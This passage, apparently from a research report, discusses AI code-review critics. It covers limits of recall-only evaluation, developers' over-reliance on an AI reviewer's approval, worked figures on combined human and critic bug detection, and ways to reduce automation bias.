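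Limiting reviews to five comments protects readers from very long lists, but it is cruder than a threshold based on value. A reviewer could list one real bug and four false alarms and still get full credit, and on clean code the limit would allow five false alarms. Yang and colleagues measure only recall, so their results need a separate measure of precision.

### Relying on a clean review

People may stop checking code themselves if an AI reviewer seldom raises false alarms. Trębacz said that OpenAI was already starting to see people rely on the reviewer to verify code, and that they might take its approval to mean the code is safe to release. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 46% of developers often worried that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower. A respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) suggested this could happen because human reviewers may assume that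 the bot would have mentioned any other issue.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on an automated aid's incorrect recommendation, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem that the aid did not flag. False alarms often lead people to stop using the aid. Removing them could therefore make programmers more willing to read a critic's objections, but also more willing to assume that code is correct when the critic reports no problems.

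Suppose a programmer working alone finds 40% of serious bugs, and a critic independently finds 70%. If the programmer keeps looking as carefully as before, the two together find 82%. If the programmer relies entirely on the critic, they find 70%. If a strict filter then cuts the critic's recall to 35%, a careful programmer and the critic together still find 61%, but a programmer who relies entirely on the critic finds only 35%, less than the 40% they would find alone.

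A critic can also draw attention away from serious problems without making anyone complacent. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which AI-written reviews changed where expert developers looked. The developers found more minor issues, but they didn't find more of the serious ones or save any time.

OpenAI recommends its reviewer as an addition to human review, not a replacement. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes have needed later bug fixes, which suggests that any harm from relying on the reviewer has not outweighed its benefits so far. They give no figures, and other changes at the company could have contributed. This measure also excludes undiscovered bugs.

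Asking people for their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation can reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that have worked for other kinds of decisions. In code review, programmers would read a change before opening the critic's comments, so the critic would save them less time.
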